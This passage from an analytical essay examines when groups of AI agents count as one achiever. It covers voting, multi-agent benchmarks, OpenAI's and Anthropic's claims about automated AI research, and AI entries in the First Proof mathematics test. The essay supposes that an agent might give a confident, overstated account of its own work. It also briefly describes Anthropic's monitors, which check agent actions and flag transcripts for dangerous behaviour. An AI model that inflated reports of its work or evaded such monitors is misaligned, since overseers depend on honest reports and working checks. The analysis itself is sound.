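10(0.7³)(0.3²) + 5(0.7⁴)(0.3) + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

Voting helps here because each copy is right more often than not. If each were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 32% of the time.

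Copies of one model have the same weights and learned from the same data, so they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. Suppose 60% of the questions are ordinary, and each copy has a 90% chance of getting one right. The other 40% are misleading, and each copy has only a 40% chance on those. Each copy then averages 70%. A majority vote of five copies is right on about 99% of the ordinary questions and 32% of the misleading ones, or 72% overall. It would score 84% if each copy had an independent 70% chance on every question. A vote of a million copies would get every ordinary question right and every misleading one wrong, so it would score 60%, which is worse than one copy.

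Shared errors also weaken best-of-k. The 20% success rate might mean that the model succeeds on 40% of its attempts at half the problems and never solves the other half. Ten attempts would then include a right answer for about 50% of problems, not 89%.

Discussion can make the copies' errors more alike. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, had five copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds. They unanimously agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five answers drawn independently. Unanimity after a debate is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is right than it appears. Mixing Llama with a different small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, even though the two models' errors overlapped less. Other pairs of models may complement each other better.

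### A million steps without an error

Voting can be very effective when the steps are small and the model is usually right. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models could usually write out the whole solution for five or six disks but failed with more.

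Their system, MAKER, uses a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini for each move. The call receives the current position, the previous move and a written strategy, and returns the next move and the resulting position. Several calls answer the same question, and an answer wins when it is k votes ahead of every other. If each call is right with probability p and all the wrong calls agree with one another, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

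1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999 and the system makes one call per move, the chance of a million moves without an error is effectively zero. With k = 3, the chance of choosing a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, and the whole run succeeds about 99.9% of the time. The k needed grows only logarithmically with the number of moves. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3, and the system made no errors.

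The calls' errors were somewhat correlated. If they had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole puzzle. The number was much higher when the system accepted very long or badly formatted answers. Discarding those answers removed some of the excess, but one move still took 18 rounds.

Meyerson and colleagues call the result a "multi-agent advantage", meaning that the group solved a problem no single agent could. This is fair for models without tools, the only kind they tested, but a model that can run code could solve the puzzle with a short program. People also made each step a single move and supplied the strategy, although models often suggest the same one. MAKER as a whole solved the puzzle, but the result didn't show that copies of a model could divide up an unfamiliar project themselves.

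### Dividing the work

In Anthropic's research product, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 decided how to divide the work and gave separate searches to subagents running a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, according to *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). On an internal test, this system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The system split the search among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

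The comparison didn't hold the amount of computing constant. Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and its single agents about 4 times as many, so a multi-agent system used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens for the task. It also said they were poorly suited to work with many dependencies between agents, including most coding.

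Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested how this depends on the task. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that worked separately, agents under a coordinator, agents that discussed the task as equals, and a mixture of the last two. They tested 260 configurations across nine models and six benchmarks, with the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps.

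| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft task, an agent looks up a recipe, places the materials and crafts the object, and each step depends on the one before. Groups gave these steps to different agents and used much of their budget on messages. Across all the benchmarks, the average effect of using a group was −0.3%, and the benefit tended to disappear once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time.

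The software and command-line results are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks. Kim and colleagues also report that, despite the limit on steps, groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The gain in financial analysis may therefore come partly from extra computing, as with Anthropic's system. The losses on the planning task are more convincing because the groups did worse despite using more tokens.

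The agents that worked separately did worst on most of the benchmarks. The system joined their answers together without a vote or any other selection, so it could not benefit from several attempts.

### Comparisons at equal compute

Groups lose much of their advantage when researchers hold the amount of reasoning constant. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested one agent and five kinds of group on questions that required connecting several facts. All had the same limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the groups 33.3% to 38.8%. With 10,000, the single agent averaged 42.6% and the best group 42.3%.

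Their explanation uses a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single agent can read and M is a message that another agent writes from C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the material it summarises, and it may leave something out. An ideal reader of C therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

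Real models don't read their context perfectly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a group of agents that worked through the question in steps beat the single agent. A group may also help when the material is too long for one agent's context. Their tests used only text questions and no tools, so they provide little evidence about long projects.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a group had beaten a model that answered once. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could answer several times and take a vote among its answers. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this isn't an estimate for the whole field. In his own debate experiment, five copies of Llama scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% and used 13,982.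 The difference in scores could be chance, but the debate used about 40% more tokens.

A group can even fail at a task that one member could do alone. In another experiment, a single copy of Llama that saw all the evidence chose the right option from four 92.5% of the time. When five copies each saw only part of the evidence and debated, they were right 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. The evidence that every copy saw favoured a wrong option, and the copies rarely shared all of their private evidence. Stronger models may share it more reliably.

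### What makes the copies one unit?

Since a group can do better or worse than its members, a milestone needs a rule for when the group counts as one achiever. Five possible requirements are shared weights, common control, a shared goal, a single budget, and sale as a single product. Three cases can test these requirements. In a council, a program puts the same question to models from different companies and combines their answers. One entrant in First Proof, a test of research mathematics, also used several models. In a fleet, a thousand copies of one model work on a thousand unrelated tasks. In a parallel-thinking mode, a company runs several copies of a model on each question and sells the combined answer under that model's name.

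| Requirement | Council | Fleet | Parallel-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common weights | No | Yes | Yes |
| Common control | Yes, by whoever runs the program | Yes, if one operator runs it | Yes |
| Common goal | Yes | No | Yes |
| One budget | Usually | Possibly | Yes |
| One product on sale | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |

A test based on shared weights would count the fleet as one achiever, even though its members do nothing together, but not the council, whose members all contribute to one answer. It would also split Anthropic's research system into two achievers because the lead agent and the subagents used different models. Weights matter for the narrower claim that a particular model did something.

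Requiring that the system be sold as one product is no better, because that depends on marketing. If a company started selling the council under one name, the council would count as one achiever even though it worked the same way as before.

Sharing a budget doesn't make copies one achiever either, since one customer can pay for a thousand unrelated tasks. But a claim should still state the budget, because it limits how many copies can run. Genewein and colleagues estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold each year. If the cost fell fourfold each year for six years, the same money would run about 4,000 times as many copies. A milestone limited to "a system that costs less than $1 million to run" would then allow a far larger group than it does today.

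Requiring a common goal gives a sensible answer in all three cases, but it isn't enough by itself. Two rival companies' agents might try to prove the same theorem independently, and if one succeeded, the other would deserve no credit. Common control isn't enough either, because one operator can run a fleet of copies with separate goals. The council and the parallel-thinking mode meet both requirements, since in each of them one arrangement directs all the copies towards one result.

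This is why whoever or whatever selects the final answer has to be counted as part of the achiever. If a parallel-thinking mode chooses among its own answers, the mode is the achiever, but if it displays ten answers and a mathematician picks the right one, the achiever is the mode and the mathematician together. A market of agents does not meet the requirement of common control because nobody directs the whole market. In a laboratory's agent workforce, some agents may count as one achiever because they cooperate on one experiment, while others do unrelated jobs and do not.

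A fleet can still reach a milestone about total output, such as processing all of a country's tax returns. For a milestone about a single task, each copy counts as a separate achiever, and anyone who announces the successes should also report the failures. Suppose 1,000 copies each attempt a different open problem in mathematics, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The company could then truthfully announce that its model had solved an open problem, but readers would probably overestimate the model unless they knew about the other 999 attempts.

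This rule counts a router with a few narrow programs behind it as one achiever. Some may object that this is too generous, but being one achiever is different from being general, and a question that needs generality can add a unified-system clause. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems which send each task to a suitable specialist are a more promising path to AGI than one ever-larger model. Their mathematical case for simple routing assumes that the router makes almost no mistakes. If people had to choose the specialist for each task, the system would not have reached AGI by itself, however good the specialists were.

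### Teams and individuals

Milestones often compare AI with "a human expert", and a group of copies can make that comparison unfair. Suppose an expert solves a type of problem in 30% of attempts, while one copy of a model solves it in 20%. Ten copies with a perfect checker succeed 89% of the time and seem far better than the expert. But an expert who also had ten independent attempts and the same checker would succeed 97% of the time.

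Nobody counts the ideas a mathematician tries and rejects before writing down a proof, which is a good reason to treat a parallel-thinking mode as one achiever despite its hidden attempts. A fair comparison would still include the resources used for those attempts, just as it would include the time the mathematician spent on rejected ideas.

Equal treatment depends on what the comparison is meant to show. To test whether a model is as able as a person, both should have the same information, tools, number of submissions and access to a checker. To test whether the system can replace the person at work, the important limits are cost and the deadline. The system may then run a hundred copies if they cost less than the expert, because being cheap to copy is an advantage. The employer could also spend the same money on several people, so the human side should be allowed to form a team.

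Giving both sides the same number of members wouldn't necessarily be fair, because people and copies may work best in groups of different sizes. Frederick Brooks argued in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because they have to communicate with one another. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that build applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger groups. Token use measures efficiency rather than quality, so this doesn't show that eight agents build the best applications. A fairer test would give both sides the same budget and deadline and let each choose its team size.

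## Who reaches the milestone when AI research is automated?

Forecasters of automated AI research usually define their milestones for a whole workforce of AI agents. A single brilliant AI programmer that needed all of a company's computers to run would speed up research very little, so the definitions have to cover how much the agents can do together and at what cost. AI companies, by contrast, mostly report figures for agents that people direct, or for the progress of the whole company, including its staff.

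### Two definitions of an AI workforce

AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in stages, and one of its early milestones is the "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines this as an AI system that lets a company use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers. Each agent must complete the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing an experiment but not deciding which experiments to run.

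A company with 200 research engineers would need the capacity to run 6,000 agents. This requirement excludes a system that is excellent but can't run in enough copies to replace a team. The speed requirement matters for work that can't be split among agents. If a programmer must fix one bug before the next becomes visible, 6,000 slow agents may take as long as one. The 5% limit leaves the rest of the company's computing for training models and running the experiments that the agents program. Without it, a company could meet the definition by using every chip it owned to run the agents, leaving none to run their code.

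Thirty times as many agents working at 30 times the speed would do at least 900 times as much coding as the human team, if the work could be divided perfectly among them. Research wouldn't go 900 times as fast, because experiments take time to run and someone still has to choose them. The definition is about what a company could run, so a company might reach the milestone while using its chips for something else.

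The group behind the scenario later adopted a second milestone. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an "automated coder", which can take over all of a company's coding. According to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), the milestone is reached when the company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

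This test doesn't need to specify the number, speed or price of the agents, because agents that were too few, too slow or too expensive to replace the engineers would fail it. But preferring AI to engineers isn't quite the same as full automation. Suppose a company can finish 100 projects a year with both AI and engineers, 60 with AI alone and 40 with engineers alone. It would rather lose the engineers than the AI, but it would then finish 40 fewer projects a year. People could reasonably disagree about whether AI had automated the coding at this company.

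### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it has reached its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It uses the term for a system that works "under human direction" on "well-defined research tasks", some of which would take an experienced person several days. The milestone therefore includes human direction, and OpenAI sets no limit on how much the system may need.

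OpenAI's own data suggest that its agents need a lot of human steering. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of the agents' successes in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier judged which of the researchers' requests the agents had completed, and OpenAI left out uncertain cases. OpenAI adds that the need for steering grows with task complexity, so tasks that would take a person a few days probably need at least as much.

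The figure is a share of successes, so it isn't enough to calculate how often agents succeed alone. If they completed 70% of these tasks and people intervened in 55% of the completed ones, the agents would have succeeded without help on about 32% of all the tasks (0.70 × 0.45). Some interventions may also have been unnecessary, since a researcher who is watching can correct a mistake that the agent would have found later.

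OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human workday. That is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent running day and night for each person. But an agent can be running without doing any work. *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, in Business Today, describes a study of Anthropic's staff in which agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, such as an instruction or an approval.

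People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. The intern is thus a set of agents with people involved at the start and end of the task, and often in the middle.

### What Anthropic means by "leads"

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale of automation levels (AL) from Epoch AI. The shares below follow from figures in Raj's *AI is now building AI*.

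| Level | What the AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Nothing, or less than at AL3 | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | 64% to 74% |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no human in the loop | None |

Mint explains in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that an AI at AL5 would find a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution, all without people. "Leads" therefore means much less than when a newspaper says a scientist leads a project, because AL4 includes a human supervisor and someone other than the AI has usually chosen the problem.

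According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic built the index by sampling its internal records from July, including Slack messages, and extracting about 15,000 tasks. It grouped these into 542 categories at different levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task and how much AI they use, and a separate Claude grader assigned the automation level.

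Claude was thus the study's subject, investigator and grader. Using a separate grader helps with one-off mistakes, but copies of a model tend to share their errors. The grader might accept an agent's confident account of its own work, or miss a decision that two researchers made in conversation and never wrote down. Both errors would make Claude's role look larger than it was, while others could make it look smaller. Comparing Claude's ratings with those of people who hadn't seen them would help show how large the errors are.

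Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A company with 1,000 research engineers would need 30,000 agents to reach the superhuman coder milestone. But the count doesn't measure the agents' speed compared with the best engineer or the share of computing they use, and it may include agents that are waiting for a reply.

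With so many agents, people can't check every action. An automatic monitor checks each one before it happens, and a second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach human reviewers. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour. The supervision in "leads" is a different job, in which whoever wants the work done decides whether the result is good enough.

### What happens without the direction

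In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed most of this direction. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resemble the data a model can handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness had six days, $3,000 of model use and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original paper then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

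The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, obtained reviews from AI reviewing tools and produced complete papers. People supplied the questions, budgets, harness and general instructions about how to organise the research. They also intervened three times, to fix a bug in OpenClaw, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for a more readable draft. They did not tell the agents which idea to try in any of these interventions.

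Both papers failed. On a scale from 1 ("Strong Reject") to 6 ("Strong Accept"), the authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1. They found a few minor results interesting and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When the AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing it. Each agent finished with more than half of its model budget unspent.

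Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so OpenClaw is unlikely to be the main cause. The evidence is still thin, because there were only two questions and the graders, who had already answered them in their own way, knew that an AI had written the papers. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since, so the result does not establish a lasting limit. It does show that "well-defined" is an important qualifier in OpenAI's description of its intern. The agents could implement experiments but were poor at deciding which ones would settle the question, a skill that the definition of the superhuman coder leaves out.

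### From a share of the work to a speed-up

It is tempting to convert Anthropic's 26% into a rate of progress. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole process goes faster by a factor of

1 / [(1 − f) + f/s].

If all tasks take equally long and are done one after another, and the 26% that Claude leads takes no time, then the term f/s is zero and the speed-up is 1/0.74, or about 1.35. Under these assumptions, a larger speed-up would require agents to take on more of the work.

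The index doesn't justify the assumptions, though. Agents take time to do the tasks they lead, and people take time to supervise them, which would make the true gain smaller. Tasks also run in parallel, so the gain from speeding one up could range from nothing, if nobody is waiting for it, to a great deal, if it delays everything else. And because researchers write more code when coding takes less effort, 26% of the work in August may not be 26% of the time that research took before AI, which is the share the formula needs.

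The most important problem is the other 74%. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, where Claude does large parts of the task, so it has probably become faster too. If that 64% went twice as fast, the 26% took no time and the last 10% stayed the same, the speed-up would be

1 / (0.10 + 0.64/2) = 2.38.

So 1.35 is neither an estimate of Anthropic's acceleration nor an upper limit on it. The law is more useful as a reminder to look for the slowest step. In June, Anthropic reported that human code review had become its bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the code, according to TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

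### The whole company

Another approach measures how quickly a company's models improve, without dividing its research into tasks. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" as two conditions. Overall capabilities must be improving, or Anthropic must expect them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, not more computing power or other inputs.

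The company reaches this milestone, with its researchers, chips and agents counted together. Anthropic could cross the threshold without Claude leading any work. If every researcher finished every task in half the time with Claude's help, progress would double and the share at AL4 would be zero. Claude could also lead most of the tasks without Anthropic crossing the threshold, if one slow human step held up all of them.

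Until the autumn, Anthropic's public position was that it had not reached this point. Its August risk report stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version called it plausible that the speed-up did exceed that factor, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

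METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. One of the main pieces of evidence, which Mowshowitz quotes, is that the models' combined benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

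Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. This reading is reasonable but depends on some judgements. METR's estimate is for well-specified tasks, while the threshold is about overall capabilities, and the failures that Kirgis and colleagues observed were on tasks that were not well specified. The interval also includes values below two. And if the rate of progress has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone has raised the rate by a factor of about 1.8. That meets the second condition only if AI has to account for most of the doubling rather than all of it.

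METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the condition for dramatic acceleration. Co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stands, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

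Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details could help other companies go faster.

People at Anthropic told METR that the acceleration came mainly from AI assistance, not from fully autonomous contributions. Staff who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* These reports come from informal polls, and METR found them hard to interpret. But they can be consistent with the company as a whole working only twice as fast, because by Amdahl's law, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work and none on the rest would about double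 the overall speed.

### Which unit each announcement supports

| Claim | Unit | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has an automated research intern | Agents under human direction | Choose and define tasks, intervene in many of them, judge the results |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D | Agents under human supervision | Give the high-level prompt and supervise |
| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast | The whole company | Everything that AI doesn't, including the most important contributions to training |

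None of these claims shows that a company has a superhuman coder. To show that, the company would have to report how many research engineers it has, how many agents it could run on 5% of its computing power, and how long those agents and its best engineer take to do the same tasks. To test for an automated coder, a company could have one team work without AI for a month and a similar team work with AI but without its software engineers, then compare what each had finished.

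## When is a mathematical result the AI's own?

A mathematical result is most clearly an AI's own when people supply only the question and judge only the finished answer. This is easier to check for a proof than for a company's research programme, because a proof may be only a few pages long and the record of what people told the system can be short enough to publish. But people can greatly affect the result without writing any of the proof, for example by choosing among several attempts, sending the system back to a promising idea, or deciding what the question means.

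### First Proof's rule

First Proof is a project by academic mathematicians to test AI systems on research-level problems. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper posing ten questions from their own research. They had proved an answer to each in about five pages or less, but had not posted the answers online or presented them in talks. They released the answers about a week later. Until then, an AI system could search the internet freely with little risk of finding the solutions there.

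The project's aim was to find out how well AI systems do "on their own, without an expert in the loop". Under a rule on its website, the AI should not rely on people "for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of the problem. The rule doesn't mention people choosing among the AI's attempts.

The test covers only the last stage of mathematical research. People had already chosen the questions and developed the concepts needed to state them. Abouzaid and colleagues consider these steps among the most important parts of the work. An AI that solved all ten questions would have shown that it can prove statements people give it, but not that it can decide what is worth proving.

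Before publishing the First Proof questions, the organisers gave many of them to the best public systems, with one attempt each, and the systems struggled. To keep the procedure clear, the organisers didn't rerun queries or discuss answers with the systems, although they expected this could get better answers. In the February round, however, anyone could enter and run their own system. First Proof didn't check how much help people gave or formally grade the answers, so each entrant had to decide what "autonomous" allowed.

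### Aletheia's six problems

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent for mathematical research built on its Gemini models, in FirstProof. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second looks for errors and a third revises, until the second part approves the solution or the attempts run out. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that they pasted in the problems word for word and passed the outputs through a fixed prompt that told Gemini to check and format them. They didn't interact with the system after that, even to ask about steps they didn't understand.

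Aletheia offered solutions to six of the ten problems. A majority of the experts consulted judged all six correct, and Feng and colleagues took "correct" to mean publishable after minor revisions. The experts disagreed only on Problem 8, which five judged correct and two did not. They largely agreed about the mathematics, but the two dissenters thought the proof left out too much detail.

Google had run two versions of Aletheia, A and B, with different base models.

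| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |
| Total correct | 4 | 5, including Problem 8 |

Neither version solved six problems. To get six, someone has to take A's answer to Problem 5 and B's answers to Problems 7 and 8. Feng and colleagues did this by naming a "preferred solution" to each problem, and they acknowledge drawing on their own expertise. Tossing a coin for each of the three problems on which the versions differed would have given 4.5 correct answers on average. Their choices therefore produced 1.5 more correct answers than chance, and one more than always using B.

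Aletheia's own checks would not have been enough to choose correctly on Problem 7. The fixed prompt classed A's solution as fixable, but Gemini's revision still contained the fatal error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examined the same solution and found that GPT-5.4 struggled to state precisely why it was wrong. An unguided checker was likely to object instead to an assumption that specialists accept in this setting. The researchers reduced the solution to the first of its two arguments and stated the assumption explicitly to test whether their checker could find the real error.

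The claim that nobody intervened is accurate for the writing of each proof, but less accurate for the score of six, which depended on two agents and on people choosing between them. Feng and colleagues publish the results for each agent, so readers can work out that the better one solved five.

### OpenAI's entry

OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the model solved Problems 9 and 10 first, then at least three more as training continued, including Problem 6 and, two days later, Problem 4. The results therefore came from successive versions with different weights. The last version could perhaps have solved all of them, but OpenAI doesn't report testing this.

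OpenAI says the work had "limited human supervision". Its staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked fruitful earlier. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they selected the best of a few attempts. OpenAI called this a "fast sprint" and acknowledged that it was not as clean as a properly controlled evaluation.

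It is hard to say whether suggesting a retry breaks First Proof's rule. The model came up with the strategy, so in one sense the person added no mathematical idea. But the person judged that this strategy was worth more time than the others, and in research that judgement can be a large part of solving the problem.

Requests for clarification are similarly ambiguous. Feng and colleagues think a proof could still count as autonomous after a reviewer asks about a technical point, if the full transcript is public and observers agree that the request contained no mathematical ideas. But they add that only an expert would know which points to ask about. First Proof asked participants to share complete transcripts if possible. OpenAI later published prompt patterns and examples meant to simulate its staff's interactions with the model, but readers can't use these to check whether a real request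 contained a mathematical idea.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI also revised its count. OpenAI first claimed six solutions as highly likely to be correct, then withdrew its claim for Problem 2 after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. That left its solutions to Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10, which it believes have a high chance of being correct.

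Together, these five and Google's six cover eight different problems. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reported that AI seemed to have solved as many as eight of the ten, at least partially. Eight is a reasonable total for everyone's combined efforts, but neither company showed that a single version of its system could solve more than five.

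Even people close to a project can describe the same human help differently. Two mathematicians used the public version of Gemini 3 Deep Think to solve Problem 10 by sampling its outputs and combining the best ones. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* calls this "not strictly autonomous", while *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, which has many of the same authors, says the model could solve the problem "out of the box".

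### Choosing an answer or giving a hint

An expert can improve the result much more by choosing an answer than by giving a hint, even though only the hint adds mathematics to the work.

Suppose a system proves a statement in 20% of its attempts, and a good hint would double that to 40%. If an expert can instead recognise a correct proof among ten independent attempts, the chance of having one to submit is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Choosing one attempt out of ten conveys only about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), but the system's owners learn from the choice which argument is sound. They wouldn't learn that by giving the system a hint, because it may still produce a convincing proof with an error in it.

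Expert selection is especially valuable in research mathematics because a wrong proof can look very much like a right one. On Problem 7, for example, someone without the relevant expertise could easily have preferred A's flawed solution to B's correct one. Feng and colleagues think First Proof's rules don't seem to forbid expert selection, but they describe it as a "potentially huge performance advantage" that has nothing to do with the AI's capability.

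A hint can sometimes still help more than selection. If the system never finds the key idea, an expert could read a thousand attempts without finding a correct proof, while one sentence about the idea might be enough. Selection also helps less when the attempts share the same errors. So it matters how many attempts the AI made and who chose between them, as well as whether a person gave it any mathematical ideas.

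### The second batch

First Proof closed most of these gaps in its next round, published in June as *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The organisers ran every system themselves, on machines they controlled. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return one solution per problem, with no further interaction. Entrants had to use publicly available models. The organisers published the logs and, for the three academic systems, the harness code.

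Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. Each solution had two or three referees, and the editors used their reports to reach one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as passes. The totals below come from the editors' decisions on individual problems.

| System | Models used | Problems passed | Cost of using the models |
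|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | Mainly GPT-5.5 Pro, with others from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | 6 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | $1,014 (estimated) |

ProofCouncil, which uses several models, beat ChatGPT 5.5 Pro by only one problem, at about 27 times the cost. The comparison is slightly unfair to ProofCouncil because errors in OpenAI's API left it with no answer to Problem 6, which ChatGPT passed with an answer the organisers obtained on a separate retry. Abouzaid and colleagues find it plausible that ProofCouncil would have passed Problem 6 as well. On the nine problems both systems answered, ProofCouncil passed six and ChatGPT four. Each system had only one full run, so a repeat might give a different margin.

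A more elaborate harness didn't always help. The UCLA system passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but cost about 41 times as much. Momus did far worse, although its developers reported signs that a technical fault had corrupted at least four of its calls.

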